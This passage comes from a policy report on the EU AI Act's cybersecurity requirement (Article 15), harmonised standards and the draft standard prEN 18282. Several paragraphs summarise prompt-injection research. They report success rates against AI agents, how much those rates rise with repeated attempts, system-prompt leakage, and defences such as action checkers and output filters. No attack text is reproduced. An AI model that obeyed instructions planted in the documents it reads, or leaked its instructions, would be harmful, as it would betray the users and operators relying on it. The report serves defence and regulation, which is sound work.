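These rates do not predict what an ordinary fraudster would achieve, because the automated attackers had ample computing power and, in the tests of filters, could see how confident the filter was, information a bank would hide. But the human participants succeeded in every scenario, even with limited feedback. Good results on a fixed test set are therefore poor evidence that a new control is "of proven effectiveness".

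Success rates per attempt can be much lower for leading models. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 such models through planted instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that every model was manipulated at least once.

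A low success rate per attempt offers little protection when attackers can easily try many times. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 from a different test, on coding tasks. The attacker's success rate rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula for independent attempts overstates the danger here, since it would give 99% for a hundred, but a provider that reported only the 4.7% would still give a misleading picture.

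### When the model has to read untrusted text

Suppose the bank uses a language model to read the payslips and letters that applicants upload. It cannot keep untrusted text away from the model, because the model has to read those documents. Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and developers solved the problem with queries that keep commands and data apart. A language model, however, receives its instructions and the applicant's letter as one stream of text. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned that developers may never fully solve prompt injection and should design systems to limit the damage, according to TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns*.

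Outer layers can limit that damage by restricting what the system does after the model has read the text. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a tool that checks each action a model tries to take against set rules. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to the defence succeeded 2.6% of the time. The test was small, with one fairly weak model and one hand-made adaptive attack, and they leave open whether a stronger attack would succeed. Such protection can also make a system less useful. They report that a system protected by a similar defence, CaMeL, completed 77% of a benchmark's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

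In the chatbot test by Deep and colleagues, the defence that worked was an output filter, ordinary software that blocks any answer containing parts of the chatbot's instructions. The researchers recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the set-ups that included it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they counted a secret as leaked only if it appeared word for word, which is what the filter blocks. A disguised secret could have passed through the filter without being counted. Most of the researchers also work for Swept AI, a company that sells tools for checking such defences.

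Their test also somewhat supports security in depth. Each defence that relied on the model eventually failed badly on its own, but a combination of them without the output filter leaked only minor fragments, in 23 of 5,000 attacks.

Neither kind of outer layer solves the main problem for many high-risk systems, which is that the decision can be harmful. A rule can stop the payslip reader from emailing customer files, and a filter can keep a password out of its answers, but a high credit score looks the same whether the applicant deserved it or a hidden instruction produced it. The bank can address this by having the model copy the income from the payslip and using ordinary software to compare the figure with tax records. A recruiter whose system judges application letters can't do the same, because there is no register to compare the letters with.

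Human review is the remaining safeguard. In ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), the French and German cybersecurity agencies recommend human supervision of critical decisions and limited access rights. But if a recruiter has to reread every letter, the system saves little work. The JRC's warning that compliance may be infeasible seems most convincing for systems like this one. Germany's agency, the BSI, has also recommended filtering and monitoring for language models. According to Security Affairs' *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*, these measures make attacks harder and reduce the harm but don't guarantee immunity. Whether that is enough under Article 15 depends on how much harm a successful attack could still do.

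### Three challenges for compliance

Four of the JRC report's authors returned to these difficulties in a journal article, *Three Challenges to Secure AI Systems in the Context of AI Regulations* (Hamon, Junklewitz and colleagues, 2024). The challenges they identify are the diversity and complexity of AI technologies, assessing AI-specific risks, and developing AI systems that are secure by design. They also note that there are no established cybersecurity practices tailored to AI. This makes the third principle harder to apply than it sounds, because only the conventional controls have been in use for decades. European standards bodies have since drafted cybersecurity specifications for AI systems in *prEN 18282* (2026).

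The diversity of AI technologies is a problem because controls designed for one are not easy to apply to another. The bank can cap how much a change in income moves a credit score, but there is no obvious equivalent for a language model that summarises letters.

Risk assessors lack data and methods. An insurer can estimate the likelihood of burglary from past claims, but the bank's estimate of how likely model evasion is remains largely a guess. This has not changed much since 2024. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still lists methods for assessing and auditing AI security among the field's priorities, and notes that risks such as training data poisoning do not fit existing audit procedures.

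Secure design is hardest for providers that build on someone else's model. A company that buys a finished language model cannot change how the model mixes instructions with data, and can apply security by design only to the system around it.

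## Harmonised standards and other ways to show compliance

After choosing its security controls, a provider must still show that the system satisfies Article 15. The simplest way is to follow a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that the Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. A system that follows one has a presumption of conformity, meaning it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. No harmonised standard exists yet for cybersecurity.

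### How a standard gains legal effect

The Commission first sends a standardisation request to the European standards organisations. For AI these are CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose members are national standards organisations. Once they accept the request, JTC 21, their joint committee on AI, drafts the text. The national members then put the draft out for public comment, a stage called the enquiry, and normally hold a formal vote before publication.

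A published standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, when the presumption of conformity begins to apply. Before citing it, the Commission checks the standard against the Act and the standardisation request. It told an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it would rely on its own staff for this check, with support from the JRC. Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

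Under Article 40, as reproduced in the European Union's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, the presumption of conformity applies only "to the extent that those standards cover" the requirements. If a standard dealt only with data poisoning, the provider would still have to prove that the system met the other requirements.

Providers don't have to use standards, but those who don't must describe in the technical documentation how their own solutions meet the Act. The bank in the credit-scoring example would have to explain why it set the threshold at a risk score of 8 and why three applications a year are few enough, and an authority could later disagree. The bank could still carry out the conformity assessment itself. Under Article 43, providers of biometric systems must go to an independent assessment body if they have no harmonised standard or equivalent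 Commission specification to apply.

### What the JRC expected from standards

In its 2023 report, the JRC predicted that the standards would cover only the state of the art, set general requirements for outcomes instead of prescribing techniques, and endorse the layered approach to security. Providers need the most help with emerging technologies, but those that relied on measures too new for the standards would have to prove conformity themselves.

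The prediction about the state of the art was correct. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) uses the term as the JRC does, to mean what is "accepted as good practice in technology". A newly published defence would be unlikely to qualify, even if it worked.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 JRC brief, points out that many AI techniques go from the laboratory into products very quickly. A company can therefore sell a system based on a new kind of model well before anyone agrees on good practice for securing it. The brief asks for standards that also suit high-risk systems built on general-purpose models.

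The Commission wants standards to specify more than general outcomes. Its checklist for reviewing them calls for reproducible tests and clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. About a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act in February 2025, and the level of detail of the technical requirements was among the main problems they found. According to the JRC's brief, a document that only gives recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity, but a long list of abstract requirements would be a burden without making compliance clearer.

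### Two missed deadlines

The Commission sent its first request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, and asked for the standards by April 2025. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. According to the JRC's brief, the committees struggled to agree on which new standards to write and what each should cover. The German standards body's project page lists 2 October 2024 as the start date for *prEN 18282*, the draft cybersecurity standard, about sixteen months after the request.

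After CEN and CENELEC missed the April deadline, the Commission replaced the request on 23 June 2025. The new request reflected the adopted Act and set a deadline of 31 August 2025, only ten weeks away, which they also missed.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to speed up their work. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they would skip the formal vote if the enquiry had a positive outcome, and would leave the comments for the next version of the standard. This saves months, but the first edition may still contain serious gaps that experts found during the enquiry.

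The first harmonised standard for the AI Act came out in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026. The standard covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to make sure it complies, but not how to secure a system. The other standards were still in development when the timeline was last updated.

The cybersecurity draft entered its enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date in its listing. DIN (2026), the German standards body, took comments until 15 July. The listing gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date, but such dates are rough. The quality management standard was listed for publication on 31 January 2027 and appeared about three months early.

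If CEN and CENELEC publish in January, providers in the areas listed in Annex III would have almost eleven months before Article 15 applies to them, minus the time the Commission needs for its review. The standardisation request expires on 28 February 2027, less than seven weeks after the planned publication, so a further delay might force the Commission to extend or replace it again.

### What the draft cybersecurity standard contains

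The contents list of *prEN 18282* follows much the same order as the JRC's procedure. The last column of the table applies each heading to the bank's public web form and is only an illustration.

| Clause | Subject | Topics in the headings | The bank's web form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Framework | How threats, vulnerabilities and measures relate, and the required outcomes | The bank records which measure answers which threat |
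| 6 | Circumstances | Operational context, assets and deployment | Anyone can use the form, and the bank retrains the model on its own loans |
| 7 | Vulnerabilities | How to identify AI-specific ones | A small change in the stated details can move the score a long way |
| 8 | Threats | How to identify the relevant ones | An applicant tries out false details |
| 9 | Risks | Which risks are relevant, and which are acceptable | The risk scores 15, above the bank's threshold of 8 |
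| 10 | Measures | Prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control | The bank takes incomes from an official register and looks for clusters of similar applications |
| 11 | Testing | When to test, simulated attacks, what the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria | Testers pose as dishonest applicants after each retraining |
| 12 | Documentation | All of the above, and the instructions for use | The bank explains why it accepts the remaining risk |

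Clause 10 is the most detailed. It covers the five items named in Article 15(5), from data poisoning to model flaws. Each item has five headings, one for each of the article's verbs (prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for). A further heading covers threats to generative AI models.

The draft uses "control" more narrowly than usual, to mean a measure that limits, contains or manages the consequences of an attack over time. On the web form, a low cap on automatic loans would be a control, while an identity check would count as prevention.

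The definitions settle some questions that Article 15 leaves open. They describe a model flaw as a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation, and a note adds that such flaws exist independently of any attack. They cover both direct prompt injection, where the attacker types instructions into the system, and indirect prompt injection, where the instructions are in a document that the system later reads. They also extend data poisoning to data that a system retrieves while in use, although the Act mentions only the training data. Planting a false policy document in an archive that a chatbot searches would therefore count as data poisoning under the draft.

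The draft's definition of cybersecurity risk may cause trouble. It comes from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and an international standard on information security, and a note describes the risk as harm "to an organization", whereas the AI Act is concerned with harm to people. By the note's wording, a bank could rate an attack that wrongly refuses loans to thousands of applicants as a minor risk, because it costs the bank little. The drafters probably didn't intend this, since the introduction mentions harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the draft separately repeats the Act's definition of risk. But the Commission has already rejected an international standard on AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, as a way to meet the Act's quality management requirement, partly because its concept of risk differed too much from the Act's.

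### How the draft compares with the four principles

The draft fits the JRC's first principle well. It applies to AI systems and treats the model as one component among several.

The draft also largely follows the second principle, since the provider uses the circumstances to identify risks before choosing measures. The draft sets up no separate system for security, so the results feed into the overall risk management that Article 9 requires. The draft standard for that wider process, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, requires providers to set their own objective criteria for acceptable risk, so the bank would still have to choose and defend its threshold.

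The draft is more lenient than the JRC on the limits of security. Both accept that nobody can eliminate all risks, but the JRC warned that some systems might be unable to comply. The draft lets a provider use alternative measures if specific techniques are "not reasonably attainable", provided it justifies them in the technical documentation. This is sensible for a field in which new defences often fail. However, a provider with a weak system could use such a justification to claim compliance, and the Commission may ask how an open-ended justification fits its demand for objectively verifiable criteria. A justified alternative must still achieve the level of security Article 15 requires, since a standard cannot lower a legal requirement.

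The draft falls short on the third principle, the integrated approach. It leaves conventional cybersecurity outside its scope, although its introduction acknowledges that the security of an AI system also depends on the underlying infrastructure and software. It also has no normative references, so it makes no other standard a binding part of its requirements. A non-binding annex recommends that companies include AI in their information security management.

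For the bank, the draft's coverage depends more on the type of risk than on the type of measure. An identity check is a conventional measure, but it could count under the draft when the bank uses it against applicants who probe the model. The risk that an intruder steals an administrator's password and replaces the model file is conventional. Article 15 covers this risk, which is among the bank's highest, but a standard limited to AI-specific risks would give no presumption of conformity for it.

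The Commission's request calls for cybersecurity specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 15(5) and take due account of the Cyber Resilience Act. If a standard covers a requirement only partly, an annex must list what is missing. The Commission could therefore cite a partial standard, but following it would give only a partial presumption of conformity.

A provider could fill the gap with existing security standards. According to the JRC's brief, controls from the ISO/IEC 27000 family, which many companies already use, are applicable to some extent. These standards give no presumption of conformity under the AI Act, so the provider would have to explain how the controls meet the remaining part of Article 15. It would also have to show that the two sets of measures work together, which was the point of the JRC's third principle. Splitting the work between standards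 is reasonable because an AI standard doesn't need to repeat established security practice, but the split makes it easy for two teams in a company to do their parts separately.

### The Cyber Resilience Act, certification and common specifications

The Cyber Resilience Act can cover much of the conventional cybersecurity of a high-risk AI system. It sets essential cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements, such as protection against unauthorised access, security updates and a process for handling vulnerabilities. Under its Article 12, meeting these requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act. *Recital 77* of the European Union's AI Act contains the same rule. Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements remain separate.

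To use this route, a provider must also demonstrate in its declaration of conformity the level of protection that Article 15 requires. According to the recital, the risk assessment should consider AI-specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning. A company that patches its software promptly but never tests its model against crafted inputs would not qualify.

Many high-risk systems can't use this route. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products made available on the market, so it does not cover a scoring system that a bank builds for its own use. It also excludes medical devices, which have their own legislation. The route suits, for example, a company that sells recruitment software for customers to install.

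Under Article 42(2), a system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme is also presumed to comply with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but only as far as the certificate covers them. The first such scheme, the EUCC, certifies products such as chips and smart cards. It may help prove that hardware inside an AI system is secure, but it was not designed to assess whether a model resists poisoned data.

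Article 41 allows the Commission to write common specifications itself if the standards organisations miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. Following these specifications also gives a presumption of conformity, and a provider that does not follow them must show that its own solutions are at least equivalent. The standards organisations have missed two deadlines, so the Commission has a good case for using this power. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it said it was not planning to, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

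The Commission added that it "could issue guidance to fill the gaps" left by the delay. It does not appear to have issued any guidelines on Article 15 since. Guidance would be quicker to produce than a standard and would show providers how the Commission interprets the law, but following it would not give them a presumption of conformity.

### Criticism of how the standards are made

In *The risk of unreliable standards*, Casarosa (2024) criticised this reliance on standards soon after negotiators agreed on the Act. She argued that the cybersecurity requirements lack detail, that outsiders have too little say in the standards, and that there is no schedule for updating them. She also claimed that Article 15 covers only model training and neglects attacks on systems in use.

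The adopted text contradicts that last claim, because Article 15 covers the whole lifecycle and lists adversarial examples, which attackers can use only once the model is running. Casarosa's example is model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by observing its answers. prEN 18282 defines this as a confidentiality attack, a category that Article 15 also lists.

Article 15 is short on detail, but EU product law has left the technical content to standards since 1985. This arrangement fails when the standards are late, so criticism of the article's lack of detail has become stronger with each missed deadline.

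Her point about updates is also fairly sound. JTC 21 has promised to start preparing the next versions immediately after publication, but has given no date for finishing them. A new edition also needs its own review and citation before it gives a presumption of conformity. Attackers can adapt to a defence much faster than that, so a provider that fully follows the standard could still have an insecure system a year later.

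Her complaint about closed procedures mostly concerns common specifications, which the Commission can write with little outside involvement. She says European standards involve more participation. But outsiders have trouble finding out who drafts those standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying, raised this with the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that large companies dominate the work, and asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the clients of participating consultants and the minutes of meetings.

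The Commission replied that it does not hold the experts' affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and a code of conduct restricts participants from revealing where others work. The Commission also rejected the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to its own expert groups, because they would exclude the companies that build AI systems and know most about them. It cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. That figure does not establish how many experts are free of industry ties, since "independents" may include consultants with corporate clients. Viewing the survey results also requires a login.

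The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho concluded that the Commission holds the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their work. She still encouraged the Commission to press them for more transparency and made a series of suggestions, which her office announced two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

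In its February reply, the Commission accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards once it has cited them, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that they form part of EU law. It does not accept that it must disclose drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, because it believes releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. A small provider that wants to prepare for prEN 18282 before the Commission cites it has to buy the draft, which DIN sells from €149.80, and the published version may differ.
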